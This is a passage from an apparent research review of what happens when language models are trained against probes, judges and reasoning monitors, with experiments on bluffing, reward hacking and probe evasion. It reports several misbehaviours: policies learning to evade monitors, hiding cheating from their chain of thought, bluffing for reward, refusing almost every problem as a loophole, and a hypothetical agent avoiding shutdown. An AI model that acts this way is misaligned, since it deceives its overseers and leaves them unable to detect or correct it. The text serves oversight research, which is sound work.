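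Drake and Eberstadt also tried pushing the activations away from the persona direction during training. In their only run of this kind, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, perhaps because the weights changed to cancel the push and that change remained after the push was removed.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with other training-time methods in nine set-ups, each with one trait the model should learn and one it shouldn't. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off than the best methods, but results varied widely between set-ups and the confidence intervals were large.

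A related method became less effective with much longer training. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on bad advice in one field at a time. They first identified a few internal features that could both cause and reverse broad misalignment when adjusted by hand. Then they added a penalty to the training loss whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. Averaged over six fields, the penalty reduced broad misalignment by 93% and lowered performance on the intended task by about 4%. But misalignment returned when they trained for much longer, and their evidence suggests that it then arose through other features or layers.

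Critics of training on model internals expect training to settle on the loophole whenever the unwanted behaviour substantially raises reward. Suppose an agent finishes more of its tasks if it avoids being switched off, and a developer penalises the avoidance with a linear probe. Because the avoidance still helps the agent finish tasks, training will tend to keep it and change only how the activations represent it. A shallow detector would then fail long before the behaviour disappeared. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts part of this argument. It warns that removing a concept's direction will eventually fail if the model needs the concept to fit the data, because the model will find another way to represent it.

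Goodfire's answer is to avoid working against what the model learns from the data, which it calls "not fighting backprop". The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, explains that the frozen reader used by Prasad and colleagues is meant to make it easier for the policy to stop hallucinating than to evade the probe.

Both sides can therefore accept that a weak safeguard sometimes holds. They disagree about how often the policy has an honest alternative that earns as much reward as the loophole, and about whether it learns that alternative in time. Most experiments with probes and judges can't settle this because nobody knows in advance how much reward the loophole earns or how hard the intended behaviour is.

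### A reward with a known blind spot

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, built a contest in which they could measure both. In one version, a model sees a short Python function and has to say whether it is correct. It can answer BUGGY and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check by running it. It can also answer CORRECT, which no test can confirm because a function that passes may still have bugs. The reward is r for a working counterexample, zero for a failed one, and b for any answer of CORRECT. On a buggy program, CORRECT is a *bluff* that always earns b, while BUGGY with a counterexample is an honest *attempt* that earns r only if the counterexample works.

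This reward can stand for any scorer with a blind spot, although no probe or judge sets it. A judge that accepts plausible claims it can't check also rewards bluffing, and so does a probe that misses one kind of lie.

Most of the runs used an artificial task in Datalog, a simple logic language. Each problem lists some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model can answer DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow, and a program can check either answer. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of b = 0.6 to DERIVABLE answers without a valid proof, to copy the blind spot in the Python task. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which they first fine-tuned on solved examples. They define honesty as the share of new underivable problems on which the model's greedy answer is UNDERIVABLE. They count a run as surviving if honesty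 ends at 60% or more, and as collapsed if it ends at 20% or less.

### When the bluff pays more

Let p be the share of attempts that succeed before reinforcement learning. Suppose GRPO samples n answers to an underivable problem, of which k are bluffs. Each bluff earns b, and each attempt earns pr on average, so the expected group mean is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting it gives the average advantages:

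bluff: (n − k)/n · (b − pr)

attempt: k/n · (pr − b)

Training on a group that contains both attempts and bluffs therefore reinforces attempts, on average, if pr is greater than b, and bluffs if it is smaller. On harder Datalog problems, whose proofs are three levels deep, p was 0.66, so r must exceed about 1.52b. If b is 0.6, the reward for a checked answer must exceed 0.91.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions that varied the task, the model and its initial skill. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. In six conditions, they also found a ratio low enough that every run collapsed. The ratio at which runs stopped collapsing was between 0.80 and 0.95 on the easier Datalog problems. For the two models trained on Python, they could narrow it only to between 0.95 and 2.0.

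The rule also covers a reward for admitting ignorance. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned 1 for a right answer to a school maths problem, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so "I don't know" earns a guaranteed b = λ and a right answer earns r = 1 + λ. The model was right 70% of the time, so the threshold is λ = 2.34. After training with a penalty four times as large, it declined at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight tries before training. Excessive caution was the loophole here, and a harsher penalty for errors made it more rewarding relative to answering.

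These runs omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which the first section describes. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that including it would move the threshold on the easier Datalog problems to about r = b, or pr/b = 0.77. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only by r − b, and dividing by their small spread magnifies the push toward honesty. They did not test this calculation with a training run.

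### Why honesty dips first

Just above the threshold, the simple rule predicts that honesty will rise from the start, but in practice it first falls. The rule covers only the problems on which the bluff is wrong. Half of the Python programs are correct, and training teaches the model to answer CORRECT on those. Because the same weights produce the verdict on every program, CORRECT also becomes more likely on buggy ones.

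To include this effect, let h be the chance that the model answers BUGGY on a given program. The program's group pushes the verdict in proportion to h(1 − h) times the difference in average pay between the two verdicts. The factor h(1 − h) is largest at h = 0.5 and zero when every answer gives the same verdict, because then GRPO has nothing to compare. Write W_t for the sum of these factors over the buggy programs and W_o for the sum over the correct ones. Honesty on buggy programs rises when

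W_t(p̃r − b) − s·W_o·c > 0

Here p̃ is the success rate of attempts, weighted toward programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The amount c is how much more the right verdict pays than the wrong one on correct programs. The coupling s measures how strongly an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on other buggy programs. Dividing by W_t·b gives the full condition:

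p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s·W_o·c/(W_t·b)

κ is the extra margin needed for honesty to rise despite the opposing effect of the correct programs. For the Qwen model trained on Python, W_o/W_t was 1.04, s was 0.89 and c equals b, which gives κ = 0.92. With p̃ at 0.67, honesty rises from the first step only if r exceeds about 2.9b. Under the simple rule, with p at 0.735, r would need to exceed only 1.36b.

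The extra margin soon shrinks, because h(1 − h) for correct programs approaches zero as the model settles on the right verdict for them, and κ approaches zero with it. After that, the outcome depends on whether pr exceeds b, provided the model still makes attempts. On the easier Datalog problems, 1 + κ started near 3.7 and fell below p̃r/b within 11 to 18 steps. Honesty in the training samples began to recover only at steps 29 to 34, partly because the optimiser averages recent gradients, so the early ones kept affecting later updates. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty dipped mildly, from 99% to between 84% and 94%.

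The dip in honesty was much deeper on Python. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model's honesty fell from 66% to zero and had recovered only to 39% by step 100. Bottman and Oblomkov also did a single training run on buggy programs alone, which makes κ zero. Honesty rose to 92% by step 10, but nothing taught the model to recognise correct programs, and by step 30 it called all of them buggy.

### The checker and the lottery

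When pr/b is below 1, each mixed group makes bluffs more common on average, but the policy can still recover if its attempts improve quickly enough. At pr/b = 0.95 on the easier problems, the reward is r = 0.737 for a successful attempt and b = 0.6 for a bluff. Attempts therefore get more reward on average than bluffs once their success rate passes 0.6/0.737, or 81%. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because the success rate has to rise from 77% to 81% before the policy stops making attempts.

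To test whether improvement determines which behaviour training settles on, one experiment replaced the checker with a lottery. The lottery gives an answer of UNDERIVABLE a reward of r with a fixed probability of 77%, whether or not the supporting list is valid. The expected reward is initially the same as under the checker, but better attempts get no more reward than bad ones. Honesty (in percent) changed as follows over four runs with each reward.

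| Run | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 | Step 100 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker 1 | 88 | 47 | 30 | 43 | 82 | 85 |
| Checker 2 | 89 | 61 | 42 | 6 | 38 | 68 |
| Checker 3 | 90 | 54 | 48 | 71 | 62 | 78 |
| Checker 4 | 88 | 58 | 39 | 72 | 69 | 83 |
| Lottery 1 | 85 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | 86 | 41 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lottery 3 | 89 | 48 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery 4 | 83 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

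All four checked runs recovered, and all four lottery runs collapsed. In the checked runs, the success rate on new problems rose to 86% or 87%. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute about 11 of the 12 points gained on training problems to better attempts and 1 to the policy attempting easier problems.

The lottery is a useful model of a bad judge that accepts sound and unsound honest attempts at the same rate. Such a judge would reward attempts just as the lottery does, even if its average verdict looked reasonable. It could still leave honesty intact if its rewards were generous, since honesty survived the lottery run at a ratio of 1.07. But it could not rescue a policy that started below the threshold.

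Just below the threshold, chance affects the outcome. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two checked runs survived, while the other was at 35% and rising when it ended. The two runs looked alike for 30 steps, and then the survivor initially fell further. Bottman and Oblomkov simulated the race based on their theory, using only runs at other ratios to set the constants. In their simulation, a run from this starting model could have either outcome at ratios from about 0.92 to 0.95.

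They also predicted, before the runs on the harder problems at 0.92 had finished, that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving 160 steps and that the lottery runs had no chance. None of the runs survived, but the checked runs ended at 20% to 47% honesty and the lottery runs at 0.2% or less, so the checker made a difference even when the policy did not recover.

### Too much pay for honesty

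Setting r very high might avoid the race altogether, but the coupling between the two kinds of program works in both directions. A very large reward for answering BUGGY on buggy programs also leads the model to give that verdict on correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this effect dominates above a ratio of about 2.2 for both Python models. The table gives the share of each kind of program that the models judged correctly at the last evaluation.

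| pr/b | Qwen: buggy | Qwen: correct | Phi: buggy | Phi: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2.0 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3.0 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

The Qwen model's two shares average 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Anyone judging only by honest verdicts on buggy programs would have chosen the ratio of 3, which has the lowest average. Each run was done only once, so we know only that the ceiling lies somewhere between 2 and 3. On Datalog the predicted ceiling is near 4, above every ratio tried, probably because the right answer on derivable problems earns more reward than the bluff, which keeps those verdicts stable.

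### Pay generously, then cut

If a policy's current skill determines whether training keeps it, a developer can raise that skill first and reduce the reward later. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend training under the checker at a ratio above 1 until the success rate has risen enough that its product with the lower r/b also exceeds 1.

On the easier Datalog problems, they trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then cut r to the level that had given a ratio of 0.95 for the original model. Because the success rate had reached 87%, the actual ratio was 1.06. Bluffs briefly returned to about 8% of answers and then declined, and honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for another 100 steps. When they used the lottery for the generous phase, the success rate didn't improve. They made the cut under the checker, and honesty then fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

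The benefit was clearer on the harder problems, where the first phase was 200 steps of training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. This phase raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. All three runs from the improved model then kept honesty at 67% or more, at a value of r/b where none of three runs from the original model had stayed honest.

However, the improved model had 200 extra steps of useful training. The original model's runs were still slowly recovering at step 160, and nobody extended them to see whether they would catch up. This version of the first phase also requires a check on both verdicts, which the Python task lacks. On that task, a reward given only for checked answers would never go to CORRECT. A generous phase on Python would have to stay below the ceiling of about 2.2, where the Qwen model's honesty still dipped to 50%. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test the schedule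 on that task.

### The truth is still in the activations

Models that collapse to always answering DERIVABLE can probably still tell derivable problems from underivable ones. Bottman and Oblomkov tested ten such models on the easier problems, using a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, when it was 99% accurate, and applied it unchanged to the collapsed models, where its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99. Each derivable problem had an underivable twin with the same facts and the same number of rules, so the probe probably wasn't picking up a superficial difference.

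The probe still ranked the problems well, but its original threshold was no longer reliable. Scores on underivable problems had moved so far toward those on derivable ones that the threshold misclassified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems. A developer who kept using it would often have concluded that the model believed its bluffs. Choosing a better threshold would require new labels.

The probe was not part of the reward, so training did not select for activations that evaded it. The fact that it still worked after training is encouraging for detectors kept out of training, but gives little evidence about detectors used as the reward.

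### Two endings from almost the same start

On the easier Datalog problems, every run collapsed when r was 0.62, and every run with the checker recovered when r was 0.74. Replacing the checker with the lottery at 0.74 made the runs collapse, even though the expected reward at the start was the same. Both outcomes tend to persist. After a collapse, almost no attempts remain for GRPO to reinforce, while in an honest policy the few bluffs receive less reward than the attempts around them. Exploitation of the same loophole may therefore stop by itself or take over, depending on the reward and the policy's initial skill.

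The honesty rate at a single step poorly predicts which of these will happen. At step 80, the second checked run in the table was 6% honest and the second lottery run was 2% honest. Forty steps later, they were at 81% and 1%. The current success rate of attempts is more informative, because it shows whether attempts already earn more reward than bluffs.

With a real probe or judge, the loophole's expected reward can also change during training. Bottman and Oblomkov fixed this reward at b and made the bluff a single word, so the policy could not get better at it with practice. If an evasion succeeds only with probability q, the comparison is between pr for the intended behaviour and qb for the loophole, and training may raise q faster than p. This may have happened with Cundy and Gleave's deceptive policies, but nobody has measured p and q together during such a run.

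The models in *Honesty Is a Race* had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, on logic puzzles, short Python functions and school mathematics. Most of the threshold measurements rest on one or two runs. The theory is a first-order approximation that replaces the interactions between problems with averages. It gives the direction of a single step rather than the course of a whole run. Using it also requires a value of p, which a developer can measure only if something can check the honest answers. For an essay or a research plan, the checker would have to be another imperfect judge.

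## Does the training do harm beyond the score itself?

A training run can produce the intended behaviour and still leave the developer worse off. The probe that supplied the reward may no longer work as a check on the model. The model's written reasoning may reveal less about what it is doing, and a policy that learns to cheat on one task may behave worse on others. A gold measure for the training task would not detect these harms.

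### The most forbidden technique

The best-known objection to using probes in training takes its name from *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a March 2025 essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In the essay, an AI produces an output X by some method M, and the developer inspects M with a technique T. Mowshowitz argues that the developer should train on X but never on M or T, because T is needed to detect misbehavior and training on T would teach the model to defeat it.

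Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI paper about models' written reasoning, so his evidence didn't concern probes. He quotes an earlier version of the argument, a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the developer stands to lose. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is deceptive. A probe kept out of training flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to

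0.20 × 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 2.6%

Now suppose the developer trains against the probe until the model passes. Every model then passes, so passing is no longer evidence of honesty. If the training makes half of the would-be deceptive models honest and teaches the other half to evade the probe, the chance of deception falls by half, to 10%. The developer still has less reason to trust a passing model than if the probe had stayed out of training. With the probe kept out, however, the model has a 22% chance of failing, and the developer then needs some other way to fix it.

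A second probe, not used in training, could restore some of the lost evidence, but only to the extent that whatever causes errors in the first probe doesn't also cause them in the second.

Some of this criticism is aimed at Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards*. In the discussion under Nanda's essay on model internals, one commenter had no objection to research as such but worried that Goodfire would sell frontier AI companies help with using internals in training, when those companies need interpretability as a held-out test. Another participant, who had talked to Goodfire, doubted that selling such help was its main plan. Goodfire says that its probe still works as a monitor after training, and its probes did rank replies about equally well on the trained policy's activations. But those probes had supplied the reward, so this was not an independent test.

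### Nanda's reply

Nanda wrote the essay in February 2026, partly to answer this objection. He points out that all training optimises some stand-in for what the developer wants. Developers accept this for a model's behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to forbid it for internals. Whether it is safe depends on facts that nobody has established yet. Internals might also make some goals easier to specify, such as behaving well for the right reasons rather than only because the model knows someone is watching.

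A commenter answered that the important thing is to keep a detector out of training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still inspect the model's reasoning and activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the misbehaviour seems to disappear, the model may have learned to hide it there as well. One reply was that "internals" covers many tools, which need not all fail together. Non-linear probes may still work when linear ones fail, and training against a probe for one concept may leave probes for other concepts working.

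Nanda is more worried about training against a probe that the developer refits every hundred steps or so than about training against a frozen one. After training against a frozen probe, the developer can probably fit a new one that works. Repeated refitting might produce a model whose activations no probe can easily use. He concedes that refitting would probably also make the training more effective, which gives developers a reason to do it.

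The probe's purpose matters too. Nanda would worry little about a probe that discourages clumsy code or helps a model adapt to a user's language. He worries more about a probe that penalises reward hacking, because it might damage the developer's ability to detect deception in general.

Nanda also questions how useful the test is at present. He knows of no lie detector he trusts. Anthropic has only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and he regards the uses described there as experimental.

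*linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a forum post, describes a small experiment in which a probe added nothing. Its author used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter model on synthetic mathematics problems with a planted loophole. A linear probe detected the cheating almost perfectly, but the model cheated by copying a value from the prompt, which anyone could see in the answer. Subtler cheats never appeared, so the experiment couldn't show whether a probe would help when cheating isn't visible in the output.

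Some commenters thought Nanda had the burden of proof backwards. One expected companies to adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it teaches models to hide things. That commenter thought developers should have to show that a method is safe. Someone who replied agreed that testing for this is a high priority and suggested that outside researchers could easily do it, but added that those researchers would also have to show that the damaged tool was worth having.

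They also disagreed about how soon the question will matter. Nanda expects that adding internals to a frontier company's training system would be too much trouble unless the benefit were large. A commenter estimated that using a probe's score as part of the reward would take a few days' work.

The forum post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise. Developers could train on internals, but they should trust the new model no more than the version from before that training. They would run their evaluations on the earlier version and make it as widely available as the new one, so that an untouched model remains to inspect. But an audit of the earlier version can't reveal a habit that the later training introduced.

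### An old probe can fail without any evasion

To judge these arguments, we need to know why an old probe stops working. The activations may have moved, in which case a new probe fitted to the current model will work. But if training has removed the information or made it non-linear, no linear probe will work, and the test is destroyed.

Activations change a great deal in ordinary training. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a public version that someone else had trained on school mathematics with GRPO. Nothing suggests that a probe supplied any of the reward. At each layer of both models, Nabi found the direction that best separated activations on 200 reasoning problems from those on 200 factual questions. A probe using this direction had an AUROC of 1.00 at the best layer both before and after training. But the average cosine between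 the old and new directions was only about 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees.

Training may not explain all of that turn. Within the original model, two methods of estimating the direction gave results with an average cosine of only 0.85. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, probes fitted to different samples from the same model also pointed in quite different directions. The high AUROC is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.99. But the activations had clearly moved. At the last layer, the two models' vectors for the same text had an average cosine of 0.49.

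An old probe can still be useful after the direction that separates the classes has turned. Suppose the averages of two classes are a distance *d* apart, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A refitted probe has an AUROC of Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An old probe whose direction has a cosine of 0.45 with the new one captures only 0.45*d* of the gap, so its AUROC is Φ(0.45*d*/√2).

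| Distance between classes | Refitted probe | Old probe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

So the same turn does little damage when the classes are far apart and a lot when they are close. Deceptive and honest answers to the same question are probably closer together than mathematics problems and trivia questions.

Evidence from real models is mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes fitted on a base model still worked after its activations were rotated by distillation, which trains the model further on another model's outputs. Bottman and Oblomkov's old probe still ranked problems correctly in models that had stopped giving honest answers. But in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps of training.

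The information in those models was still there. Without using any labels, the paper ran the old and new versions on the same inputs and fitted an affine map between their activations:

**h**_old ≈ A**h**_new + **c**

This restored the old probe's performance in all nine cases. The result also implies that a fresh linear probe could have worked, because substituting the map into the old probe gives

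**w**·(A**h**_new + **c**) + b = (Aᵀ**w**)·**h**_new + (**w**·**c** + b)

which is itself a linear probe on the new activations. A map like this could be useful when expert labels are expensive. However, a developer would probably fit it on ordinary text, and it might not hold for unusual answers that training had made common.

Even a sharp drop in an old probe's accuracy is poor evidence that a model has learned to hide something. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) studied models adapted to a task through changes to the prompt. A probe fitted under the original prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, and between 0.16 and 0.73 on the adapted model's activations. But adding meaningless padding of the same length lowered scores similarly.

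### Can a new probe still find the property?

The more serious test is to fit a new probe from scratch after training against a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* did this for the earlier models trained to stop complying with harmful requests. It also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against probes for dishonesty. The table gives the AUROC of the new linear probe at the best layer. All the models in the table were trained against continually updated probes, either one linear probe or a set of 16 non-linear ones.

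| Model and property | Before training | Trained against one linear probe | Trained against 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The property remained almost as easy to detect as before. For harmfulness, the paper also compared frozen probes, continually updated probes, and probes discarded and refitted from scratch after every step. When training used a single linear probe, the new probe's AUROC ended within 0.01 of its starting value in all three cases. With the 16 non-linear probes, it fell by 0.02 to 0.04, about the same amount in all three. Nanda's prediction that refitting would do more damage did not hold here.

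Training against a frozen linear probe shifted the activations of harmful and benign texts together, in the direction that lowered the score, until the harmful ones crossed the probe's fixed boundary. The two groups stayed separate, so a new probe could still tell them apart. When the probe was updated during training, its direction changed with the activations, by as much as 90 degrees.

Refitting could still be more dangerous over a longer run. The penalty on a frozen probe falls to zero once every activation is safely across the boundary, but a refitted probe is fitted to whatever difference remains, so the penalty continues to act on it. These runs lasted only 30 or 50 steps and trained a small set of added weights. Even so, a few later layers became harder to probe when the probe was refitted from scratch each time, which is one sign of the predicted damage and would be hidden by reporting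 only the best layer.

A commenter on Nanda's essay argued that if training has moved a model's activations several times and a new probe has worked each time, the next refit may work too. This may be right about any single round, but the risk accumulates over many. Nobody has measured the chance that a refit makes the property undetectable, but if it were an independent 1% each time, 50 refits would have about a 40% chance of making it undetectable at some point.

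Another limitation is that the main comparison scored held-out texts from the same labelled dataset used to fit the probes. An auditor would care more about harmful answers that the trained model writes itself, since training selects for those that score low. The paper does show a new probe scoring one of the trained Llama model's own answers, a harmless dessert recipe for a "bomb", and the probe gives its highest scores to the word "bomb". The paper takes this as evidence that harmfulness is still detectable, but the probe might only be responding to the word.

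How well a probe transfers between datasets also matters more than these small changes. The dishonesty probe did almost perfectly on data like its own, but on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, its AUROC was 0.73 before training and 0.72 or 0.69 afterwards. The training preserved most of the probe's limited usefulness on MASK. The low starting score supports Nanda's doubts about how good the probe is in the first place.

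These harms are uncertain, but the training had clear benefits. The Qwen model's honesty score on MASK rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the detector, while its general ability held steady. Its answers stayed coherent, unlike many from the harmfulness runs. Abliteration, a method that removes the direction associated with refusing requests, also had little effect on the models trained against updated harmfulness probes. It raised the harmfulness score of the standard Llama chat model from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the probe-trained models by no more than 0.07, because those models rarely refused outright and so had little refusal to remove.

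#### Is a reward safer than a gradient?

Nanda's side of the discussion worried less about a probe that only supplies a reward, with no gradient passing through it. One commenter argued the opposite, because differentiating through a probe might defeat only that probe, whereas a policy that has to lower its score without the probe's gradient might learn something that defeats many probes.

*RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) provides partial evidence that the harm extends beyond the probe used in training. Policies rewarded for evading one probe could also evade unseen probes of a similar design, although some other designs remained effective.

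*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* tested both kinds of pressure on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. In one experiment, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, with a probe's toxicity score added to the loss, so gradients passed through the probe. The training probes ended with an AUROC between 0.942 and 0.958, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Newly fitted probes reached 0.957 to 0.973, at least as good as without the penalty. This fits the commenter's claim about gradients, although the changes are small.

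In the other experiment, the original model wrote five replies to each prompt. Either a probe or an ordinary text classifier picked the most and least toxic, and the model then learned from those pairs with DPO. Before training, 23% of its replies were toxic.

| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies after training | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, newly fitted probes |
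|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | not applicable | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, the probes did worst in the run that had not used a probe. The paper suggests that training on a probe's preferences helps preserve the features that the probe uses. If so, avoiding a model's internals in training would not necessarily keep them readable by probes.

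Chance is a simpler possible explanation for the gap between 0.770 and 0.926. Each row comes from a single run, and a less toxic model produces fewer toxic replies on which to test a probe. The paper measured toxicity on 100 prompts. If it used a sample of that size for the AUROC, only about 11 replies in the first row would have been toxic, and the gap would be about 1.6 standard errors.

We also can't infer much about reinforcement learning from DPO here, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, because the policy couldn't be rewarded for writing a new reply that evaded the probe. Nobody has yet compared training through a reward with training through a gradient, using the same probe and amount of optimisation, and then tested the resulting models with a range of held-out probes.

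#### When the information disappears

In at least one case, training on a model's internals has destroyed information, as critics fear. In a separate experiment, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* trained a model to make its internal state more similar to a reconstruction of that state from probes. The model did so by discarding what the probes could not recover, and newly fitted probes lost accuracy as well. This objective differs from a penalty on deception, so the result doesn't show that such penalties have the same effect. It does show that a developer shouldn't assume a new probe will always work.

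### Keeping the reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour, but training could spoil this test too. Mowshowitz's essay recounts that OpenAI found penalising suspicious reasoning helped at first, but with more training the model kept cheating and stopped revealing it in its reasoning.

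In March 2025, OpenAI therefore advised developers not to apply strong optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of frontier models. The simplest way to follow this advice is to hide the reasoning from whatever sets the reward, as Kenton and colleagues did in their debate experiments.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct reward for reasoning that looks good, but training still affects it, because a high grade for the answer also reinforces the reasoning that came before. This mostly favours reasoning that leads to good grades, regardless of how it reads. If the policy gets those grades by fooling the grader, training will also reinforce the reasoning that helped it do so. The hidden text might then describe the trick openly, which may be useful to a developer.

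Training against a probe can change a model's reasoning even when no grader reads it. In the Countdown runs, the probe took its input from an activation at the end of the reasoning, and the policy filled its reasoning with stock phrases that raised the probe's score. A developer who wants to keep reasoning readable therefore has to consider both where the probe takes its input and what the judge sees.

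Indirect pressure is harder to avoid. A developer might read the reasoning, find that the model is exploiting a bug in a training task, and fix the bug. Cheats that don't show up in the reasoning would remain, and after many rounds of fixes they may be the only ones left. OpenAI raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it. If users can see the reasoning, their ratings may also influence it. Mowshowitz suggests a short hidden pass that first checks whether the full reasoning is safe to show, so that a company doesn't have to train the reasoning to be presentable.

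Companies also pay for every token of reasoning, so they have an incentive to shorten it. Shorter reasoning leaves less to inspect, even if shortening it doesn't teach the model to hide anything. Keeping the reasoning from graders also can't guarantee that the reasoning is complete. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its written reasoning.

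Developers can also train against a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for doing this more than once. It warns that later models could partly inherit the problem if Anthropic used the affected models' reasoning as a starting point for theirs. The post doesn't treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because it says the company's risk report relies little on readable reasoning. It credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding the problem, since OpenAI's models seem quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave.

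### From one cheat to others

Learning to exploit a scorer may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. The emergent misalignment experiments in the previous section make this plausible, but the models in those experiments learned by imitating bad examples. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking learned during reinforcement learning can also lead to wider misbehaviour.

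A simple numerical example shows how that could happen. Suppose a model is generally inclined to break rules in 2% of its attempts and cheats in half of those. In the other 98%, it cheats 1% of the time. Cheats from the first group make up 1.00% of all attempts, and cheats from the second group make up 0.98%. If training rewards every cheat, about half of the cheats it reinforces come from the general inclination, even though only 2% of attempts had that inclination at the start. Training therefore strengthens the inclination along with the particular trick.

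A possible remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that the shortcut is allowed. In the same example, if the model then takes the shortcut in half of all its attempts, whatever its inclination, only 2% of the reinforced attempts come from the general inclination, so training does little to strengthen it. The model still learns the shortcut, but the hope is that it won't use it, or anything like it, once the permission is gone. The percentages are invented, and a real model's inclinations don't divide so neatly.

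Inoculation prompting seems less effective at preventing the cheating itself. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to reduce reward hacking in a coding task, found that inoculation prompting gave only modest protection, with some loss of performance and large differences between runs. Penalising answers flagged by a monitor reduced cheating more than removing them from training did. But when the monitor was inaccurate, penalties harmed the model's programming ability more than removal did. Some of the policies learned to exploit the monitor.

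If rewarding cheating causes wider misbehaviour, a monitor can prevent it only by stopping those rewards. A policy that learned to evade the penalty would keep cheating, with the same effects on other tasks, while the developer saw a low probe score. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, most runs with an ordinary probe penalty ended with the policy cheating and evading the probe.

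Some kinds of exploitation may spread to other tasks more easily than others. In Wang's runs, the answers that fooled the judge contained what looked like ordinary mistakes in arithmetic or planning. In the DeepMind baseline, the policy claimed that sound problems were flawed and wrote fake reviews in the judge's voice. If exploitation spreads only when a model learns to deceive, the DeepMind policy should be more likely than Wang's to misbehave outside mathematics. Researchers could test this by giving both policies unrelated tasks where they could mislead someone, and comparing each policy with its own starting model.

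## How would over-optimisation be detected?

The reward rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the scorer, so a developer has to compare it with a measure that training doesn't optimise. The best comparison is with trusted labels, such as checked answers or an expert's verdicts, even if there are only a few hundred.

### Comparing the proxy with trusted labels

The basic procedure has five steps:

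1. Before training, set aside a fixed set of problems that training will never use.
2. At each checkpoint, have the policy answer all of them with the same settings. Collect greedy as well as sampled answers, because sharpening can raise sampled accuracy without any learning.
3. Score every answer with both the proxy and the gold measure.
4. Plot both averages against the training step and against the KL distance from the starting model.
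5. Track the gap between the averages, the correlation between the two scores and, for a judge, its MCC.

Plotting quality against training steps shows when quality began to fall. Plotting it against KL distance makes it easier to compare runs that learn at different speeds, since a run with a low learning rate can show no drop in quality after 100 steps only because its policy has hardly changed. Gao and colleagues found that this comparison is fair only between runs that use the same optimisation method.

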